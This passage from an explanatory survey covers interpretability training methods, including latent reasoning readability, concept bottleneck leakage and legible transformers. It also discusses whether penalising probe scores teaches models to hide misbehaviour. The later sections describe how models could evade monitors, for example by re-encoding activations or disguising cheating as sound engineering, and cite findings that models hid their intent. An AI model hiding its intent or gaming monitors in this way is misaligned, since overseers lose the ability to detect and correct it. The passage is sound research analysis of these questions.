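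Engels and colleagues calculated the model's *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can read. It is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. To decide which figure was right, they removed the information about every token with a probability below 3%, and the model performed as well as before on their benchmarks. Even in the first revision, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that the top token alone was nearly always enough with gentler sampling.

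In one of the exceptions, the model was asked for a word-level palindrome. It first favoured "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", but "All for one and one for all" slowly gained probability and replaced it. Removing the second phrase's probability early could prevent the switch. The model was therefore using information beyond its top tokens, but people could still read that information as a mixture of words.

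Readable vectors don't fully explain how the model reaches an answer. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* distinguishes understanding snapshots of a computation from understanding the algorithm that connects them. For example, researchers asked the model for a number sequence in which "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show a digit the model had used. The follow-up also found that, on problems where scrambling the reasoning hardly affected the answer, the model settled on its answer before it had finished writing the reasoning.

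### Whether the token or the target matters

A token guarantees a definite word to look at, which a vector does not, but only training on human text gives that word its usual meaning. Reasoning made entirely of tokens can still be hard to read, as R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning was, and people can mostly read DiffusionGemma's vectors even though they are not tokens.

Supervision matters more, as long as the target is human language. CODI directly trains activations only to match other activations, and its vectors seem to be readable mainly because the same weights are also trained to produce text. The link between vectors and text can weaken once training no longer includes the text. Engels and colleagues expect that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes could make DiffusionGemma's vectors much harder to read, and Cywinski and colleagues worry about the same thing in models that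 learn latent reasoning without training on written reasoning. Even a target in plain English works only if the vector holds the information, as SIM-CoT's repeated "People" shows.

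## Training losses that assign a meaning to activations

SIM-CoT sets a target for the words that a decoder writes from each reasoning vector. Developers can also set a target for the activation itself. They do this with an *auxiliary loss*, an extra term computed from activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes training worsen text prediction more in order to meet the target. Developers can also use such a term to penalise high scores from a probe for bad behaviour, but this trains the score to be low rather than to match a correct label.

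Suppose an auxiliary loss trains one number in a model's activations to be 1 when a text is about dogs and 0 otherwise. A low loss shows that the number matches this label, at least on text like the training text. But later layers might not use the number and might get their information about dogs from another direction instead. Even if they use it, the model may encode more information about dogs elsewhere, which someone who watches only the labelled number would miss. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the number matches its label, that the model uses it, and that nothing relevant is encoded elsewhere.

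### Predicting the next token from a middle layer

The easiest target to find for training hidden layers is the one already used for the output. Image researchers used it before transformers existed. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes *deeply-supervised nets*, in which every hidden layer has its own classifier and training minimises the final loss plus the losses of all these classifiers. The aim was to train better networks by getting error information directly to the early layers, rather than to make them more readable. However, according to *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020), simple classifiers on hidden layers can lower the performance of very deep networks.

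When each layer has its own classifier, training does not determine how the layer encodes information, because the classifier can adapt to a re-encoding of the layer. When all layers share one classifier, they cannot each be re-encoded differently, because a single classifier cannot undo a different re-encoding for each layer.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models with a shared classifier, the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. They wanted to generate text faster by stopping at an early layer and having the remaining layers check several early predictions at once. Ordinary models are poorly suited to this. When Llama 1 7B completed a short program, it needed an average of about 23 of its 32 layers per token, and all 32 for the word "for" at the start of a loop.

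Let $g$ stand for the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax, $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and $y$ for the next token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\big(-\ln g(h_\ell)_y\big), \quad\text{with } \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1$$

This is the usual cross-entropy, applied to the logit lens at each layer. The weights $w_\ell$ grow with depth, since prediction is easier in later layers. With the settings for Llama 2 7B, layer 16 has about a fifth of the last layer's weight. Using every layer's loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues used only some of the layers' losses at each step. They also skipped layers at random during training, skipping later ones more often, so that the model would depend on them less.

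The table compares the original models with the same models after further training of this kind. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a model that always gave equal probability to 8 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, middle layer | Wikipedia perplexity, last layer | MMLU, last layer |
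|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0% → 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 55.2% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 31.2% → 24.8% |

Before this training, the middle layer of Llama 3 8B predicted text about as badly as a model that gives all of its roughly 128,000 tokens equal probability. Elhoushi and colleagues suspected that Llama 3's middle layers were worse than Llama 2's because Llama 3 had trained on four times as much text, and a separate test supported this. Middle layers without a training target may therefore move further from the output dictionary as pretraining goes on.

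The new loss trains middle-layer probabilities directly. A probability of 0.7 for "Paris" at layer 16 is therefore a forecast of the next token from the information available at that layer, which the plain logit lens did not guarantee. The table doesn't isolate the method's effect on the last layer's performance, because its models also trained on 52 billion or more extra tokens. A cleaner comparison used models trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens, with and without the method. With it, the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others.

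The middle layers improved much more at predicting text than at recalling facts. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on trivia questions when stopped at layer 16 rose from 0.6% to 11.8%, but the full model still answered 56.8% correctly. Much of the factual recall apparently still happens in later layers.

An early-exit loss also gives no reward for making intermediate steps readable. For the question about the animal that spins webs, it rewards "8" at every layer and never "spider". The readout at each layer resembles the tuned lens's prediction, except that here training has changed the model to fit the lens. Running the Jacobian lens on such a model would show whether the intermediate steps have moved to earlier layers or become harder to find.

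*A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) uses early exits to limit hidden computation rather than assign it a meaning. The method first trains a model to stop at a suitable layer for each token, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage earlier stops, so that complex reasoning has to move into written text. In preliminary experiments, the model varied the number of layers it used from token to token, but stronger pressure to stop early lowered the quality of its text.

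### Concept labels and leakage

People can also supply the target. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an input for concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the answer, such as the species, from those scores alone. The loss has one term for the answer and one for each concept:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_i, c_i)$$

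Here $\hat c_i$ is the model's score for concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is the label. A user can overwrite a score and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs in an X-ray can set the score for that concept to 1.

Even when a model computes its answer only from labelled scores, those scores can carry information that their labels don't describe. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to score images of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to decide from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so every concept label was 0 and gave no information about parity. Odd and even digits were equally common, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time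 if the scores carried only the labelled information, but it was right 69% of the time.

The extra information was in the exact size of the scores. Suppose the first network gives an image of a 9 a score of 0.02 for "is a 4" and an image of a 6 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "no", and the concept loss is small for both, at 0.020 and 0.001 nats. But a threshold between them separates the odd digit from the even one. In the experiment, the scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. Researchers call this *leakage*. Training did not reward it, because the first network had finished training before the second began to learn parity.

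If the two parts train together, the loss on the answer does reward leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive, but gave it labels for the signs of only two. When those two signs differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number, so the labels predict it no better than chance. Given a random "yes" case and a random "no" case, the two labelled signs rank them correctly three-quarters of the time and tie otherwise. Counting ties as half, the best possible score from those two signs is 0.875, which a network using the true labels achieved. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third sign.

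*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the scores $\hat c$ add to the yes/no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the three-number task, the two signs differ half the time, and one bit of uncertainty remains when they do, so $H(y\mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. A score of 0.999 means that nearly all of this half bit leaked.

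Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop this leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of randomly chosen rounded concepts can carry a lot of information about an image. They also added an unlabelled unit for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably learn that concept. Removing correlations between the concept representations didn't work either, because each representation could still predict the other concepts.

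*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower performance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak by different amounts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that can reveal leakage. One retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the answers. The other replaces the model's scores with the true concepts, and if accuracy falls, the answers depended on something other than what the concepts mean.

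#### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because people can rarely label everything that matters for a task. On a bird-identification task with only 22 labelled concepts, a model with very little leakage named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled activations alongside the 22 concepts reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the first model's.

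The hybrid could have predicted species from its many other activations without using its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a loss term that measures the error in the species prediction when the true labels replace the concept scores, which encourages the network to rely on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the low-leakage model, almost as many as two separate runs of the low-leakage model shared with each other (4.45). Without the extra term, the hybrid shared only 2.01.

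This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses its concepts, and correcting them also improved its answers. But an auditor would want to know what the other 500 activations contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong, because although such a model misidentifies more species, its concept scores still account for every answer it gives.

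Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with no concept loss, only the term that overwrites certain neurons with the true labels. Without the overwriting, those neurons still ranked an image with the concept above one without it 81% of the time. Training a network to use labels placed in certain neurons can therefore also teach it to predict those labels there.

### Sixteen labelled dimensions in a language model

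Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, did something similar in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in its residual stream as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept got one to four dimensions. The other 3,056 dimensions had no target, so the flags were not a bottleneck.

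The training text was 50,000 synthetic documents that other language models had written with a known set of concepts. A label recorded whether writing the text required knowledge of a concept, even if the word for it never appeared. For example, a question about the world's most popular pet counted as being about dogs.

In the first stage of training, Ye and Cui wrote the correct flag values into the 16 dimensions at every layer, so the model could learn to use them before it had to produce them. In the second stage they stopped doing this and added the loss

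$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{position}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{d}\big(h_{k,d}-\hat h_{k,d}\big)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of layers, $h_{k,d}$ is the model's value for flag dimension $d$ at layer $k$, and $\hat h_{k,d}$ is a fixed positive number if the concept is active and zero if not. The weight on this loss rose gradually.

The loss fixes how these 16 coordinates are encoded, because a rotation that mixed them with other dimensions would raise the loss. The other dimensions can still be rotated among themselves as freely as before. A rotation of all 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million free angles, and fixing 16 dimensions removes only about 1% of them.

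The model set its flags reliably from layer 5 onwards. Ye and Cui then overwrote them while the model answered the prompt "Tell me a funny story". The story was about a dog when the flags for animals and dogs were on, and featured owls and squirrels when animals was on and dogs was off. When programming was on as well as animals and dogs, the story was about a dog learning to code. Switching off a concept's flag also worked when the prompt had asked for that concept.

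So the model clearly responds to the flags. In the first stage of training, the flags gave it correct information about the text it was about to predict, and the ordinary text loss rewards using such information, although Ye and Cui find the response surprising because they think nothing in the training required the model to use the flags. The steering test also repeats the setup of the first stage, in which the flags were set from outside at every layer. Training a model without that stage would show whether it comes to rely on flags that it only has to produce.

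Ye and Cui also tested whether the new model kept the same information in its 3,056 unlabelled dimensions. They trained linear probes on those dimensions and on all 3,072 dimensions of the original model.

| Concept | Probe accuracy, original model | Probe accuracy outside the flags, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
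| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The drop is much larger for the five flagged concepts than for finance, so the training seems to have moved some information into the flags. Ye and Cui's explanation is that a second copy takes up space the model could use for something else. But a probe could still detect programming 93.2% of the time without the flags. Monitoring only the flags could therefore miss some of what the model represents about these concepts.

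This kind of training may work even with imperfect labels. The forum post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a tiny network that compresses each colour into four numbers. Training pulled red towards a chosen point, although pure red was labelled "red" only about half the time and some other colours were occasionally mislabelled as red. Red still ended up where intended, and the other hues formed a colour wheel around it. The post notes that colours have a simple natural geometry, which concepts such as deception probably lack.

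### Pressure without labels

Another approach is to push activations towards a form that people find easier to read, without choosing what each one should represent. *Softmax linear units*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, do this by changing the function in the feedforward layers. They multiply each neuron's input $u_i$ by its softmax share:

$$v_i = u_i\,\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

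With two neurons, inputs of $(3, 0)$ give about $(2.86, 0)$, but inputs of $(3, 3)$ give only $(1.5, 1.5)$. Neurons that are active together weaken each other, which favours codes with few active neurons. According to the summary in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), this made more neurons interpretable at first glance with little loss of performance, but such changes can also hide features. For example, a network could spread a feature over many weakly active neurons and use a later matrix to enlarge their activations. The readable neurons would then omit some of the information the network uses, much as a rounded concept score does.

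Oskin's own transformers, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, restrict the units further. Each feedforward layer computes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$A=\sigma(W_a x),\qquad B=\sigma(W_b x),\qquad h=\big[A\odot B\,;\;A\odot(1-B)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A unit in the first half of $h$ is near 1 when both its inputs are near 1, so it acts like "A and B", and a unit in the second half acts like "A and not B". The values in the attention heads have the same form, and the matrices that write to the residual stream are unrestricted.

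The design fixes the range of such a unit but not its meaning, although Oskin describes the meaning as fixed. If we reverse the sign of the weights behind one entry of $B$, that entry becomes $1-B$, "A and B" trades places with "A and not B", and the next matrix can compensate for the swap. Which of the two units contains the "not" is therefore a convention.

#### A penalty that switched units off

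A value of 0.5 is hard to read as either "present" or "absent", so Oskin added a penalty of $v(1-v)$ for every value $v$ in $A$ and $B$. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it should push values toward 0 or 1. However, many units became constant, and only 2% of the feedforward values both varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1.

A short derivation shows why the penalty allows this. Let $m$ be the average of $v$ over many tokens. The variance of $v$ is $E[v^2]-m^2$, so $E[v^2]=\mathrm{Var}(v)+m^2$, and

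$$E[v(1-v)] = E[v]-E[v^2] = m-m^2-\mathrm{Var}(v) = m(1-m)-\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The penalty can be the same for a useful detector and a dead unit. A detector that is 1 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest has $m=0.5$ and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is $0.25-0.25=0$. A unit that is always 0 has $m=0$ and no variance, so its penalty is also 0.

For a fixed average, the identity shows that more variance lowers the penalty, so Oskin's description of the penalty as a variance minimiser is misleading. But the penalty can also move the average, and this can switch a unit off. Suppose a new unit gives 0.4 when its feature is present and 0.1 otherwise. Both values are below 0.5, so the penalty pushes both towards 0, and the unit switches off unless the text loss pushes the 0.4 up strongly enough. It then tends to stay off, because the slope of the sigmoid is $v(1-v)$, which is only about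 0.001 when $v$ is 0.001.

The repair is another loss term, which penalises a unit if its variance falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{floor}} = \lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_c\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_c}{\tau}\Big),\qquad \tau=0.003$$

Here $c$ runs over the units. A detector that is on for 1% of tokens has a variance of $0.01\times0.99$, or about 0.0099, which is high enough that this term does not penalise it. The term does penalise a detector that is on for fewer than about 3 tokens in 1,000, and many specific topics are rarer than that. The term has to apply from the start of training because dead units recover slowly.

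With the variance floor, the share of decisive, varying feedforward values rose from 2% to 25%. Oskin then let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical operation and an ordinary GELU, and the share reached 78%. The loss partly trains for what these percentages measure, because Oskin's measure uses the same variance threshold as the loss. Many units also lie just above the threshold, so the share can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints.

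The measure can also miss units that matter. A value that varies between 0 and 0.1 has a variance of at most 0.0025, so it counts as constant. But the network can still use that variation by multiplying it by ten in the next matrix, just as the parity network used small differences between concept scores.

#### Decisive units without names

Without labels, people still have to find out what each unit detects. Some units are easy to interpret, such as a group in the last layer that responds to comparatives, negations and verb forms like "has" and "had". But the logit lens could decode the output of only 38.7% of the feedforward units into a recognisable category. The figure was 65.3% with a tuned lens instead. The abstract features in the middle layers were the hardest to name.

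The model also spreads its computation over many units. Removing any single "A and B" unit hardly changed the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. Oskin tried to reduce the duplication with a penalty on correlations between units, the most direct attempt in any of these studies to stop a model from keeping copies elsewhere. Changing a concept required editing a median of 562 units that were active together in the earlier model, but only one with the penalty. However, uncorrelated units can still share information, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with their concepts, and the penalty did not cover the residual stream. The share of decisive, varying units also fell to about 62%.

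#### Tying attention to the vocabulary

Before settling on this design, Oskin (2026) tried to make attention heads readable by tying their outputs to the token embeddings, so that every output would decode into tokens. *Legible-by-Construction* reports that the heads stopped responding to the context and wrote the same thing everywhere. Oskin suggests that a constant output can lower the loss by supplying the overall frequency of each token, much as the tuned lens's constant vector did in early layers, so the head doesn't have to detect anything.

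This explains why a constant would emerge first, but not why the heads never learned anything more useful. The early-exit results show that targets from the vocabulary do not always cause such a collapse. Elhoushi and colleagues applied their loss to the whole stream at a layer, so no single head's output had to correspond to tokens. Oskin concludes that a constraint should apply to what a head detects, not to what it writes.

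### What the different guarantees cost

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their costs are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Target met? | Does the model use it? | Nothing relevant elsewhere? | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit, Llama 2 7B | Much better than before | Not tested | No, later layers add more | MMLU 43.1%, was 46.0% |
| Bottleneck with little leakage, 22 concepts | Yes | Yes, by design | Nearly | 47.6% of bird species |
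| Hybrid bottleneck, same 22 concepts | Yes | Yes | No, by design | 73.3% of bird species |
| Concept flags | Yes, from layer 5 | Yes, when set from outside | No | Perplexity 11.16, was 11.04 |
| Legible transformer | Mostly, but there are no labels | Yes, as a group | Not shown | LAMBADA 23.2%, ordinary model 25.4% |

The legible transformer is probably slightly worse than an ordinary model, although Oskin describes their quality as equal. The two were equal on a grammar test, but on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the legible model's perplexity was worse, at 143 compared with 109. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the gap. However, when Oskin trained the ordinary model and two related legible models for twice as long, the ordinary model did better on all the reported averages.

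The flags barely raised perplexity because there were few of them. Perplexity rose to 12.04 with 64 reserved dimensions and to 12.22 with 128, although 128 is only about 4% of the stream's dimensions.

Training an activation to match a label and getting the model to use it can therefore be easy. Preventing the model from using other information is much harder, as the two bird models show, and would probably be harder still in a language model. Five yes/no concepts carry at most five bits per token, and the residual stream carries all the other information around them. To prevent this, developers would have to make the model predict text from labelled concepts alone, and people would have to label almost everything that affects the next word.

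## Why training on a reading can spoil it as evidence

Developers who have a probe for cheating may try to make a model cheat less by penalising the probe's score during training. But the penalty lowers the score whether or not the model is cheating.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses.

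In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Under this rule, developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on a technique for examining that process. Mowshowitz calls breaking it the "Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would lose sight of what a model is doing just when they most need to know. Training on written reasoning can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent.

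Yudkowsky describes two effects of training but doesn't say how large either one is. Much of the dispute is about which is larger and whether anyone could determine that.

### What a silent detector is evidence of

Suppose a detector fires on 90% of bad cases and 5% of good ones, and 20% of cases are bad. Out of 1,000 cases, it does not fire on 20 bad ones and 760 good ones. When it does not fire, the chance that the case is bad is therefore 20 in 780, or 2.6%.

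Developers then train the model against the detector. The model may still misbehave as often as before, while the detector now flags only 5% of bad cases and 1% of good ones. An unflagged case would then have a 19% chance of being bad, hardly lower than with no detector. Alternatively, training may have reduced the misbehavior, so that perhaps only 10 cases in 1,000 are bad and the detector still flags nine of them.

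| Per 1,000 cases | Bad cases | Silent and bad | Silent and good | Chance that a silent case is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Training taught the model to evade the detector | 200 | 190 | 792 | 19% |
| Training removed most bad cases | 10 | 1 | 980 | 0.1% |

The detector is silent 982 times in the second row and 981 times in the third. Developers who see only the detector's results cannot tell these models apart, although one misbehaves 20 times as often as the other.

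Alarms keep more of their value than silence does. Before training, an alarm was right 82% of the time. In the second row, the detector fires on 10 bad cases and 8 good ones, so an alarm, though rare, is still right more than half the time.

The calculation in each row follows Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{silent})}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{good})}$$

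Training can change both factors on the right. Developers want it to lower the share of bad cases, but it can also raise the detector's miss rate, which spoils the reading as evidence.

### Testing with a detector or training on it

Matt MacDermott applies the same reasoning to whole models in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Suppose 90% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a *misaligned* one, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model can make it pass. If the developer adds the test to the loss, a model that passes probably has about the same 10% chance of being aligned as any other. If the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards every model that fails and tries another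 idea, the chance is 50%, because 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones in every 100 would pass.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker to give £1,000,000. Asking passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" is quite a good test, but it stops working if a poster announces the phrase and the prize beforehand, because anyone can then look up the translation.

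The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about what gradient descent would do, as MacDermott acknowledges. The 50% also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which a commenter on the post doubts. If they tend to succeed or fail together, a pass after many failures is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, even though nobody trained on the test. For example, if there is an equal chance that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do, the average is still 10%, and a pass on the first attempt still gives 50%. But ten failures in a row would make it much more likely that none of the ideas work, so a pass on the eleventh attempt would give only 19%.

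A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also raise the share of aligned models. Suppose it raises the share from 10% to 60% but leaves the test unable to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. A model that passes is then aligned 60% of the time, which is better than MacDermott's 50%. The reply suggests this could happen if training shapes a model's values early, before the model can fool the test, and those values persist.

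The arithmetic is right, but developers cannot tell from a worthless test whether the share rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, so they would need some other measure. The reply also describes a worse outcome, in which misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. Rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes could cause this, since a dishonest model would hide mistakes that a mostly honest one would admit.

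### Direct and indirect pressure

The damage may depend on how a probe's score is used in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda distinguishes adding the score to the loss, which passes gradients through the probe, from adding it to the reward in reinforcement learning, which does not.

Take a probe for cheating with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$. Suppose the activation is $(2,1)$ when the model is cheating and $(-2,1)$ when it is not, so the scores are 0.88 and 0.12. If developers add $\lambda s$ to the loss, where $s=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ is the score, the slope of the penalty with respect to the activation is

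$$\frac{\partial(\lambda s)}{\partial h}=\lambda\,s(1-s)\,w$$

Each training step therefore pushes the activation itself away from the probe's direction. This is direct pressure.

The 90-degree rotation from the re-encoding example turns the two activations into $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The old probe now scores both at 0.27, so it can no longer separate them. If the two cases are equally common, the average penalty has fallen from $0.50\lambda$ to $0.27\lambda$. But if the next matrix reverses the rotation, the model cheats as often as before. A new probe with $w=(0,1)$ separates the cases perfectly, scoring them at 0.88 and 0.12.

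The two encodings have the same loss without the penalty, but adding it gives a lower loss to the one the old probe cannot read. In a real transformer, moving information about cheating out of one direction would be enough, without a complete rotation.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. If the reward is $R(y)$ minus a penalty on the probe's score, the average is

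$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big[R(y)-\lambda s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The score depends on the weights too, because the weights produce the activations. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\big[R(y)-\lambda s_\theta(y)\big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla s_\theta(y)$$

Standard policy-gradient training leaves out the last sum, which passes through the probe, because it treats the reward of each sampled response as a fixed number. The remaining sum only makes whole responses more or less likely. It does not directly push the model to write the same response with different activations, although the activations may still change as a side effect.

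Selection among responses can also train a model to evade a probe. Suppose an honest solution to a coding task earns 0.6 points on average and has a probe score of 0.1. Cheating openly earns 1 point and has a probe score of 0.9, while cheating and describing it as sound engineering earns 1 point and has a probe score of 0.1. If the full probe score is subtracted from the points ($\lambda=1$), the net rewards are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so the disguised cheat does best. If the model already disguises its cheating in one response out of ten, training will quickly reinforce the habit. If it does so once in 100,000 responses, training may hardly ever sample the disguise, and the model can come to favor the honest solution first.

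Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model while it reads the response. The score then depends only on the text, so the last sum is exactly zero. The trained model can still lower its penalty by writing misleading text, but not by changing its own encoding.

A commenter on Nanda's post expects indirect pressure to damage more readings than direct pressure, because a gradient through one probe will probably break only that probe, whereas a policy learned from rewards may evade several. Nanda considers this an open question. He notes, though, that developers have used reward models for years without very bad effects on interpretability, and that these are essentially linear probes on a final residual-stream vector. The comparison is limited because a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, which makes it more like the frozen copy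 than like a probe on the activations of the model in training.

### Rewards that leave beliefs alone

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training language models on readings in the straightforward way would spoil the readings as evidence, unless interpretability were thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. But Byrnes thinks a different kind of learning system could avoid the problem, and that the human brain is an example.

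People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so some innate reward seems to respond to a belief, much as a developer's reward might respond to a probe. Yet people do not generally escape the feeling by coming to believe the friend is fine. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs improve by predicting the world better, and reward changes only how good or bad a thought or plan seems, so it cannot directly alter the beliefs it responds to.

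Byrnes corrected part of this on 13 February 2026. Suppose the belief system already contains two plans for deceiving someone, and only one sets off the alarm. If the plan that doesn't set it off came up by chance, the system would learn to repeat it, even though the reward would not have created it. The system could also reach that plan gradually, through plans that set off the alarm less and less. So separating beliefs from desires removes direct pressure but leaves the selection that also occurs in policy-gradient training.

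It is hard to see how to apply this to a language model, which uses the same weights to predict and to choose what to write. A commenter suggests *gradient routing*, which would let penalties from a reading change only the parameters responsible for desires, but concedes that such parameters may not exist. The brain is also a weaker example than it seems, because Byrnes says that people often learn to avoid triggering their own social reactions while still understanding well how others feel. Their beliefs about others' feelings stay accurate but no longer affect the reward, much as a model can retain information that a probe no longer detects.

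Another commenter describes a way to make training favour readable results. An automated process improves the model's performance by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights. The model has to understand the prompt for this to work, so people can usually understand it too. They read it only at the end and start again if they dislike its contents. Their opinion plays no part in the rewriting, so it creates no pressure to hide anything from them. The method may stop working if more capable models can follow instructions that people can't understand.

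### The case for training on internals

Nanda thinks that forbidding the use of internals in training is an "isolated demand for rigor". All training uses some imperfect measure of good behaviour, such as ratings of a model's outputs, and a model can learn to satisfy any such measure in the wrong way. Internals might also reveal things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. Nanda does not know whether developers should train frontier models this way, and argues that researchers should find out.

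The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the dispute, Wentworth also opposes training on ratings of outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

Bronson Schoen has a better explanation of why internals might deserve special treatment. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations. If they train on activations and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, they have no earlier stage to check. This argument is strengthened by the fact that a low probe score is useful only as evidence, whereas good output is useful in itself, even if the model produced it for a bad reason.

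Nanda replies that "internals" covers many techniques, which need not all fail together. A nonlinear probe or an Activation Oracle may still work after training has broken a linear probe. Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, and does not trust any existing lie detector for language models. If the detector in the calculation above failed to flag 50% of bad cases and correctly left 60% of good ones unflagged, the lack of a flag would lower the chance of a bad case only from 20% to 17%, so little evidence would be lost by spoiling it. But this argument only covers today's detectors, and developers could continue the practice after better ones become available. Schoen expects them to assume that a useful method does no harm until somebody proves otherwise.

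#### How hard the feature is to hide

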